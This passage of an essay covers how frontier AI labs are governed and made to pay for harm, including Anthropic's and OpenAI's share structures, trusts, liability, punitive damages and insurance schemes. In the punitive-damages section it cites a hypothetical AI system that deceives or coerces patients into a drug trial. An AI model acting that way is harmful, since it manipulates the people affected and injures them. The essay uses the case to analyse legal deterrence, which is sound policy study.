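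The pledge can also make a gamble more attractive. In the earlier small-lab example, a founder with half the shares and savings of 1 chose the cautious plan because she could lose nearly everything under the fast one. If she has pledged 80% of her shares to charity, the cautious plan leaves her with 7. The fast plan gives her a 90% chance of 9 and a 10% chance of 1, which she values as much as a certain 7.2. She switches to the fast plan, as she did when she sold some shares to a venture capitalist, because she now has less to lose compared with her savings. The charity's expected donation is also larger under the fast plan, at 28.8 instead of 24.

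A founder who wants to help other people should also count the harm to them, which averages 50 under the fast plan. If she weighed that harm even a fifth as much as the gift, she would choose caution. She could do so without a pledge, but a pledge may be some evidence that she cares about other people.

Anthropic's founders could keep their power over the lab after giving away almost all their shares. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they control Anthropic's majority vote through a jointly owned company, and that each founder can stay in that company by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering.

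About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a donation programme in which the company matches each donated share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer ones. This can tie a generous employee more closely to the share price. If a longer-serving employee pledges $2 million of stock, the gift and the match are worth $8 million. A safety delay that lowers the price by 5% would then cost her chosen charities $400,000, four times what she would have lost had she kept the stock.

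Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might support nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. Together with the founders' pledges and the staff programme, this brings the share of the company dedicated to public purposes to roughly 20%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

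If the board agrees, the fund can receive another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the offering price of $83, which would put the first threshold at about $124.50. An extra 2% would then be worth about $45 billion. The fund would receive nothing extra if the share price stayed just below the threshold, so managers who cared about the fund's work would have a reason to take risks to reach it. The board could refuse to add shares after a year of careless releases, but Anthropic has not announced such a condition.

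The gifts could also affect people who monitor the labs from outside. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder whose causes include AI safety, was founded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit still gains when the shares rise, at least until it sells them. A safety group that relied on gifts of Anthropic stock would be in a similar position, and it would have less money to spend if its own criticism lowered the share price.

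Charities can avoid this dependence by selling donated shares promptly and diversifying. The founders could help by giving their shares as soon as the restrictions end in 2027, instead of waiting in the hope of making a larger gift.

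## Who can overrule investors: boards, trusts, share classes and profit caps

A share normally combines cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to part of the profits, with control rights, which let the holder decide what the company does or choose who decides. A company can separate the two, which is how Anthropic's founders can give away almost all their shares and still outvote everyone else. Labs have separated them so that investors can supply money without deciding how careful the lab should be.

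The fewer shares a lab's controller owns, the more her decisions depend on what she wants for reasons other than money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety delay would cost the lab's shareholders 100 in total. A controlling founder with 10% of the shares would lose 10, while one with 0.2% would lose only 0.2 and could more easily choose the delay. The smaller stake also makes it easier to waste shareholders' money. If a project cost shareholders 100 and was worth 1 to the founder personally, she would refuse it if she owned 10% of the shares and approve it if she owned 0.2%.

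The holdings that Financial Express lists for Anthropic's seven founders add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, or a little over 9% of the company. Each founder needs to keep only 2% of their shares to retain a say in the controlling vote, so the seven could keep that say while together owning less than 0.2% of the company.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

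Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware law, which governs both companies, also requires directors to consider the people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

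This duty leaves directors a lot of freedom because the law does not specify how much weight to give each interest. Suppose a delay would cost shareholders $5 billion and spare other people $8 billion of harm on average. Directors who approved the delay would have a good legal defence even if they admitted that shareholders would never recover the money. Directors who refused it would usually have a good defence too, if they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve.

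The people at risk cannot enforce the directors' duty to weigh their interests, because Delaware allows only shareholders to sue over it. Someone injured by a model could still sue over the injury. In a listed company, shareholders who sue over the duty must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares.

Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they choose the standards themselves. The Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, carried by Boston 25 News, cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

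Public benefit status matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties in 2022 if they had refused Elon Musk's offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what Musk would do with the site. But there are few listed public benefit corporations, and the others, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are all much smaller than the two AI labs.

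### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table's sources are NDTV Profit and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
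| N | Strategic investors such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board, though accounts differ on one seat | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

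Class F gives the founders control as a group. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei has no more formal say than the others. Any four can choose the directors the trust does not choose and decide most other questions that go to shareholders. If no four founders agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Ordinary shareholders could therefore have the deciding vote if the founders disagreed over whether the company had become too cautious.

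As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for a majority. With three left, two could direct 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Until then, selling more Class A shares does not dilute it (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Class T is meant to protect the company's purpose. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were serving when Lichtenberg wrote in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. To dismiss Amodei, they would have to elect directors willing to do it.

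Class N shares keep strategic investors out of general shareholder votes. Google cannot convert its Class N shares into voting shares, because they become Class A only when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google still has influence as Anthropic's supplier.

UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from theirs. The company also said the structure could make an unwanted merger harder.

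### Who chooses the seventh director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four directors, and that the founders' majority decides the other three. The Associated Press reports that the trust controls only three seats outright. It says the trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

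Both accounts probably describe the same arrangement, with the Associated Press giving more detail. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of directors, and thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. If the Associated Press is right, the trust can't install or remove a fourth director without the committee's agreement. The founders also can't fill that seat without the trust's nomination.

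Nasdaq's rules ordinarily require independent directors to choose nominees for the board. Anthropic expects to use an exemption for companies controlled by a single party, which would let its nominating committee include directors who aren't independent.

The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on 7 October, before the listing. A director had resigned from one of the trust's seats in May, and the trust had not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties. The trust had therefore gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to. If the tie-breaking rule still applied after the listing, a long dispute over the seventh seat would favour Amodei.

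### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors could terminate the trust. But loops found no such power in the company charter, which required the trust's agreement to convert its Class T share into an ordinary one. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

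The listing may have changed whose votes are needed to overrule the trust. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if employees join them. Popular AI says that employees' Class E shares vote on "specified protections", which fits this reading but does not confirm it. NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe the share classes without mentioning an override. There is probably a way to overrule the trust, but these accounts do not show who can use it.

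Whom the trust can restrain depends on who can remove it. If ordinary shareholders could remove it with a supermajority, enough of them might do so after a damaging delay. If only the founders and staff acting together could remove it, investors could not threaten it, but it could not restrain founders who had their staff's support. According to thezvi, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the employees who pledged the most, often the richest, would have the most votes.

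### OpenAI's capped profits and its 2023 crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which could not sell shares. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

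On paper, this board had more power than Anthropic's trust, because it could dismiss the chief executive itself. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, which brought him back. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

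Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be correct, since inaccurate information about safety would have given directors good reason to lose trust in him.

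### OpenAI's present structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Altman had argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many competitors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. It also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

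The change greatly reduced what the nonprofit could gain if OpenAI became extremely valuable. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. At a company value of $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, and its 26% stake would be worth $312 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake, leaving aside the warrant. The stake is better for the nonprofit at any value below about $1.35 trillion. (OpenAI never published all the caps, so the $1 trillion is invented.)

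The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

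Normally, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee takes part in that decision only if it chooses to intervene.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and so supervise themselves. One exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board. Another is Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

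The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a safety delay lowered its value by 5%, the foundation would lose $13 billion, while a similar fall at Anthropic would cost its trust nothing. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that it was hard for directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

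If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the conditions in their agreement, according to a critic whom Fortune quoted in June. OpenAI has since delayed its listing, which Altman said was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The attorneys general would have to approve any change to the agreement. Anthropic made no comparable agreement with a regulator when it set up its trust.

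### When one founder has control

At Meta, which also develops frontier models, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes with less than a fifth of the shares. No trust or foundation chooses Meta's directors. Other shareholders could neither stop him from delaying a model for a year nor force him to delay one.

Control of this kind has sometimes protected a founder from shareholders who wanted more caution. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised such concerns at its annual meetings. Reducing investors' power makes a company safer only if the people who gain that power are more careful than the investors.

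Anthropic spreads the power to overrule investors among seven people instead of one and gives the trust a say over the board. But the seven have worked together for years and may often agree. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is more like Meta because its June 2026 listing concentrated power in Musk.

Founder control has become common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping control. The figures also don't measure safety.

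### Four objections to special structures

The critic Weiss makes four objections to relying on structures like these. The first is that formal control does not remove informal power over money and computing. Two events at OpenAI support this. In November 2023, its directors had every legal power they needed and still lost. SoftBank, one of its largest investors, had also reserved the right to invest much less if the 2025 restructuring did not go ahead. Google and Amazon have no general vote through their Class N shares in Anthropic, but they supply much of the computing power it needs.

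Defenders of formal control can reply that it still determines who has to persuade whom. Anthropic's investors wanted a settlement with the Pentagon, but they had to ask for it, and the company kept its bans. A lab can also depend less on investors by holding cash. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. That is nearly twice what it must pay for computing in the year to September 2027, and it excludes what the company raised in its listing. A lab with this much money can survive a long delay even if investors refuse to provide more. But cash would not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because it was their staff who were threatening to leave.

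Weiss's second objection is that independent overseers may know too little to use a veto well. Suppose that 5% of a lab's releases are dangerous and would each do 1,000 units of harm, and that halting any release does 100 units. Overseers with no other information should let every release go ahead, because the average harm is only 50. If the same overseers, with the same authority, had a test that catches 80% of dangerous releases and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, they should halt the releases it flags. About 30% of those would be dangerous, so their average harm would be about 296.

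OpenAI's old board seems to have lacked information about what managers were doing. Toner said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Anthropic's trust may lack technical expertise. None of the four trustees made a career in AI research, and thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The defence is that trustees mainly need to choose good directors, who can then hire experts and question managers. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. OpenAI has addressed the need for expertise more directly by appointing Kolter and Christiano, who can judge technical evidence themselves but still need managers to show it to them.

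The third objection is that profit caps can weaken owners' interest in long-term value. Suppose a lab is worth 60 today and could be worth 80 in five years if it built a reputation for careful work. Shareholders whose total return is capped at 60 would gain nothing from the extra 20, so they would rather take their money now.

A cap can also discourage risk-taking, though. In the earlier small-lab example, shareholders preferred the fast plan's 90% chance of 80 to the cautious plan's certain 60. With a cap of 60, they would expect only 54 from the fast plan and would choose the cautious one. A cap of 100 would make no difference, because neither plan could return that much. OpenAI's cap of 100 times the first investments was probably too high to affect most decisions in its early years.

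Defenders of OpenAI's old structure could add that the nonprofit controlled the company and was entitled to everything above the caps, so the party with the most to gain in the long run was in charge even if the investors had lost interest. This defence only works if the nonprofit can use its control, which it could not do in 2023. Anthropic has never capped its shareholders' returns, so the objection that capped investors lose interest does not apply to it.

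Weiss's fourth objection is that ordinary company law already protects cautious directors, which would make special company forms less necessary. US courts seldom second-guess business decisions that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. If the directors of an ordinary company delayed a model's release by six months because an accident would drive away customers, a shareholder who sued them would almost certainly lose.

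The protection is weaker when directors admit that they are putting someone else ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of the classified advertising site Craigslist had adopted to preserve its community spirit. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a measure for a purpose that did not aim to increase the company's value for shareholders. A lab that wanted to prevent harm it would never have to pay for might face the same difficulty. Public benefit status removes this difficulty and would also help directors who wanted to turn down a high offer for the company.

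Under either kind of law, shareholders who dislike a delay can usually wait for the next election and replace the directors who approved it. Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares prevent this, as does the foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors. Weiss's last objection is therefore stronger against public benefit status than against special voting rights.

### Publishing who can stop a release

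Outsiders will find it hard to judge any of these structures without knowing who makes the decisions. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus explicitly requiring managers to leave decisions about dangerous releases to the board. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that labs publish records of who can stop a release.

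For OpenAI, such a record would list Altman or his designee and the Safety and Security Committee, and would make clear that the internal advisory group can only recommend. For Anthropic, it would show whether anyone below the board can stop a release that Amodei wants, and whether he can overrule them. The record would be easy to produce and useful to investors, customers and regulators. It would also make it harder for a lab to deny that it had ignored its own procedure.

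One objection is that a list of formal powers would miss the informal ones. A record published in October 2023 would have shown OpenAI's board in charge of its chief executive. A lab could also list a committee that had never stopped anything and never would. A lab would reveal more by publishing, after each release, whether anyone had objected and who had overruled them. But staff might then avoid putting objections in writing, particularly if lawyers could use them against the company after an accident. Naming individuals could also expose them to pressure, so a lab might do better to publish job titles and let an outside evaluator check the details.

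### Letting the whole world invest

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers widening the ownership of AI labs instead of shielding them from their owners. People and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more companies developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). The companies would operate under stronger corporate governance and their host country's regulations.

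Bostrom compares his model with a secret government project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory like CERN. His model uses company law and property rights that already exist, so it would need less negotiation than an international laboratory. It would also give foreigners a share of the profits. A country whose citizens and pension funds owned part of the leading lab would have less to fear from its success, and perhaps less reason to start a rival project.

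The most obvious objection is that poor people cannot buy many shares. If Anthropic divided all its shares equally among the world's population, each person would get about two, worth roughly $180 at the offering price. That is more than many people could afford to invest. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but poor governments have little to spend, and some would keep the profits. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country not to seize the company once it became powerful.

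Bostrom's model also leaves open how much control the new owners should have. Anthropic's listing let ordinary investors share in its profits but gave them almost no power over its decisions. Giving investors around the world real votes would make the company answer to more people, though people without shares would still have no vote. Investors could also use their votes to demand faster releases, although those with broad portfolios might prefer caution.

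## Making labs, insurers, rivals or investors pay for harm

A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if nobody is watching. Take the safety work from the earlier examples, which costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. If a disaster would do $500 million of harm to other people and the firm had to pay for it, the work would save the firm $20 million on average (4% of $500 million). That is more than the work costs, so the firm would do it without a bonus or an audit.

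Making a firm pay for the harm it causes works best under strict liability, which applies however careful the firm was. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, victims must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care, so a court still has to judge the firm's hidden effort. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that courts should treat training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous, a legal category that carries strict liability. He thinks strict liability's main advantage over regulation is that the labs, which have most of the expertise, have to find out which precautions work, so the government doesn't need to know.

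Liability can also give a lab a reason to check its customers. Suppose a lab's model and a deploying firm's product together cause harm worth 100. A court finds the lab 60% at fault and the firm 40%, but the firm has only 10 in assets. In some US states, victims can collect only each defendant's share, so they get 60 from the lab and 10 from the firm. In most states, according to Weil, they can collect the full 100 from the lab, which can try to recover the firm's share. The lab gets back only 10, so it pays 90 in total. An indemnity from the deploying firm would not help, because the firm would still have only 10 to pay with.

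### A firm worth 80 that can do 500 of harm

Now suppose the firm that can do 500 of harm is worth only 80. Its owners can lose no more than that, so the safety work saves them 4% of 80, or 3.2, and they skip it. They would do it only if they had at least 250 to lose, the same amount as the bonus the investor had to offer in the one-link example.

The firm also has no financial reason to make a disaster less severe. A safeguard that cost 1 and cut the harm from 500 to 100 would save victims 20 on average, but the firm would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI company whose system might kill a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, more harm doesn't affect the company's finances.

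Whether real labs are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, assumed that no company could buy more than $20 billion of liability insurance. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic's ability to pay was in doubt then, but the $131.7 billion in cash it held in June 2026 would cover that sum more than six times. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash would have just covered the hurricane damage, but less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic.

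Trout also objects that the standard model counts only the money a firm has now. Executives may care more about future profits, or about who builds the most powerful AI. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash for accidents. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but it suggests that making labs able to pay would solve only part of the problem.

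### Punitive damages for near misses

Victims cannot collect after a large enough disaster, so Weil would make firms pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system struggles to recruit patients for a drug trial and deceives or coerces some of them into joining. Those who fall ill sue. The court would award compensation for their losses, plus punitive damages to reflect how much worse the system's behaviour could have been.

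His formula, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets each victim's punitive award at

N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the firm released the system. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how much preventing this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

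Suppose the firm worth 80 can also have a small accident that does 2 of harm, with a 50% chance if it skips the safety work and a 10% chance if it does the work. Let E_P equal E_A. If the firm skips the work, N is 25 and C_T is 1, so a small accident costs it 50 in punitive damages. If it does the work, N is 5 and C_T is 0.2, so the award is still 50. The firm can pay that amount, although it could not have paid 500. Doing the work cuts the chance of paying the award from 50% to 10%, which saves the firm 20 on average, so it does the work.

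The scheme relies on small accidents being much more common than disasters. If small accidents were only five times as common instead of ten, the award would have to be 100, more than the firm owns. Awards could also exceed what a large lab can pay. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected harm of $80 billion. A one-in-100,000 chance is an expected harm of $800 billion, several times Anthropic's cash.

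Those two figures also show how much would depend on the jury's view of the risk. Weil suggests that experts could use model evaluations to estimate it. He argues that even large errors are acceptable if juries are right on average, because firms respond to what they expect to pay. But nobody could easily check whether juries were right on average about a disaster that has never happened.

US law would have to change too. Courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed the victim's loss. The award in the example is 25 times the loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable.

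A firm might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose it could spend 3 on filters that stopped every small accident but no disasters. The filters would save it 26 on average, so it would buy them and skip the safety work. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the formula to put heavy weight on how closely each accident is related to the disaster. That would help when the filters stop only some accidents. But the weight only affects the size of an award, and a firm that has no small accidents never has to pay one.

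*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that some disasters may come without warning, that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that governments are often immune from lawsuits. Courts also couldn't realistically hold a lab responsible for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up and so made the whole industry race faster.

Weil still wants liability to be the main way of governing frontier AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a reply to three researchers who saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. His proposal now includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted his talk in February. Insurance would make moderate damages awards easier to collect, but Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cover at most about $10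 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

Suppose a law makes the firm worth 80 buy insurance for the full 500. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is 25 if the firm skips the safety work and 5 if it does the work. If the insurer can tell whether the firm does the work, the firm saves 20 on its premium by spending 10 on safety, so it does the work.

If the insurer can't tell the difference, it charges 25 either way. The firm is then less careful than it would be without insurance, because it no longer risks even its own 80. A deductible, the part of a loss the customer still pays, could put the 80 back at risk, but risking 80 wasn't enough to get the work done before. A flat premium of 25 would at least discourage firms from starting projects that earn less than their expected harm.

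The insurer can rely on imperfect inspections. If it takes 20 off the premium after a clean inspection, the inspector only needs to catch skipped work more than half the time.

Trout finds that insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance also seems to have reduced serious pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information about their security. That protects the insurer from claims without making anyone safer, so Trout favours strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court.

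Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and when a risk could bankrupt them, they cannot wait to learn about it from claims. Competition can reduce this effort, because once an insurer has helped a client become safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium. Trout therefore prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He contrasts two ways a government could require AI companies to buy insurance.

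| | Weaker design | Trout's preferred design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deploying firms | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no captives |

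A captive is an insurance company that covers only its parent. Large labs could use captives to comply with the weaker design, and outsiders would then have no new reason to inspect the labs.

The preferred design has the opposite problem, because ordinary insurers might refuse to offer so much cover. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a premium of 6–10% of the limit, and he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He suggests that governments encourage labs to form a mutual and threaten to make insurance companies share the risk if they don't. Governments have intervened before, when insurers would not cover early nuclear power plants and when they offered little affordable terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001.

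A frontier lab could afford Trout's policy. At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A premium that small would do little on its own to change a lab's behavior. The main benefit would be inspection by an insurer that stood to lose money from a disaster. But a mutual would belong to the labs it inspected and would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit of its policies. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund his research.

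Late in 2025, when Trout was writing, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as wrong answers and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, so insurers could still dispute those claims. More insurers were starting to exclude AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI. Catastrophes were largely uninsured, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

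### Insuring AI agents task by task

Insurers have more information for setting prices when an AI agent does a defined job and leaves a record of its actions. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers should price each monitored task instead of setting one price for a product. The same agent might do no harm when it reads files for an analyst but lose a lot of money when it moves funds for a bank.

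Their method scores each action in the record, mainly by how hard it would be to undo, and combines the score with what the customer has to lose. In a simulated group of customers, it reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. With a single price for the product, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000–20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

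Accurate premiums only determine who pays for a loss. To prevent losses, the insurer also has to stop or review risky actions. Suppose an agent is about to make a database change that has a 2% chance of destroying data worth $50,000. A $200 human review that catches four out of five such mistakes prevents $800 of losses on average, so it is worth doing. Xu and colleagues tested such controls on 1,000 records of agents doing programming tasks, and estimated that the controls cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

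There is not yet a substantial history of claims against AI agents, so the researchers estimated losses using their own rules and assumptions. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295, but the risk score was only modestly better than chance at ranking programming tasks by how likely they were to fail. These results are stronger evidence that premiums should depend on the task than that insurers can already set them accurately.

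A faulty update could also make every copy of an agent fail at once. Suppose such an update costs each customer $10,000 in one year out of a hundred, and each loses $100 in the other years. An insurer with a million customers would be no safer than one with a thousand, because the bad year would hit every customer at the same time. Xu and colleagues say insurers would need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for such losses.

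Insurance could also reduce the agent provider's own safety work. Suppose the provider could spend 10 to make an agent safer and save its customers 20 in losses. Uninsured customers would pay more for the safer agent. But if customers have full insurance at a flat premium and the provider owes nothing for failures, neither the customers nor the provider has a reason to pay for the improvement. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging lower premiums for safer agents or by recovering its losses from the provider, but Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses.

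### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when a lab causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state funds in which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. US nuclear operators already have a similar duty. If an accident exhausts one operator's insurance, all of them must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor.

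If the firm worth 80 caused 500 of harm, its rivals would owe the remaining 420, split in proportion to how risky each one was. Three rivals with risk scores of 1, 2 and 4 would pay 60, 120 and 240.

The firm itself still loses only 80, so its own incentive does not change and the scheme has to work through its rivals. The firm's safety work would save them 16.8 on average, of which 9.6 would go to the rival with the largest share. The firm needs 6.8 to make the work worthwhile, and that rival would be willing to pay that if it could verify the work. If seven equal rivals shared the bill instead, each would save only 2.4 and might wait for another to pay.

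Friedman expects rivals to monitor one another, share safety tools, agree on audits and perhaps set up a mutual insurer. They would understand what they were inspecting better than most investors do. But a lab has strong reasons not to let a competitor inspect an unreleased model, so an outside evaluator would probably have to do it. The labs might also need an exemption from competition law to agree on safety rules.

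The formula for dividing the bill is another weak point. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. These measure the size of a lab's AI business rather than how careful the lab is. A large lab could double its safety testing and still owe the same amount, though selling less would reduce what it owes.

Rivals' willingness to pay also depends on how often courts hold the firm liable. If courts did so for only a quarter of its disasters, the largest rival's expected saving would fall from 9.6 to 2.4, and that rival would no longer pay for the work. Friedman acknowledges that his proposal does little if labs are rarely liable.

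Friedman also considers letting rivals pay before the responsible firm has lost everything, for example if that firm is close to an important safety discovery. If rivals started paying once the firm had lost 40, the firm's own saving from the safety work would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. He suggests making the firm repay the money over time, but it may never be able to.

### Capital posted before release

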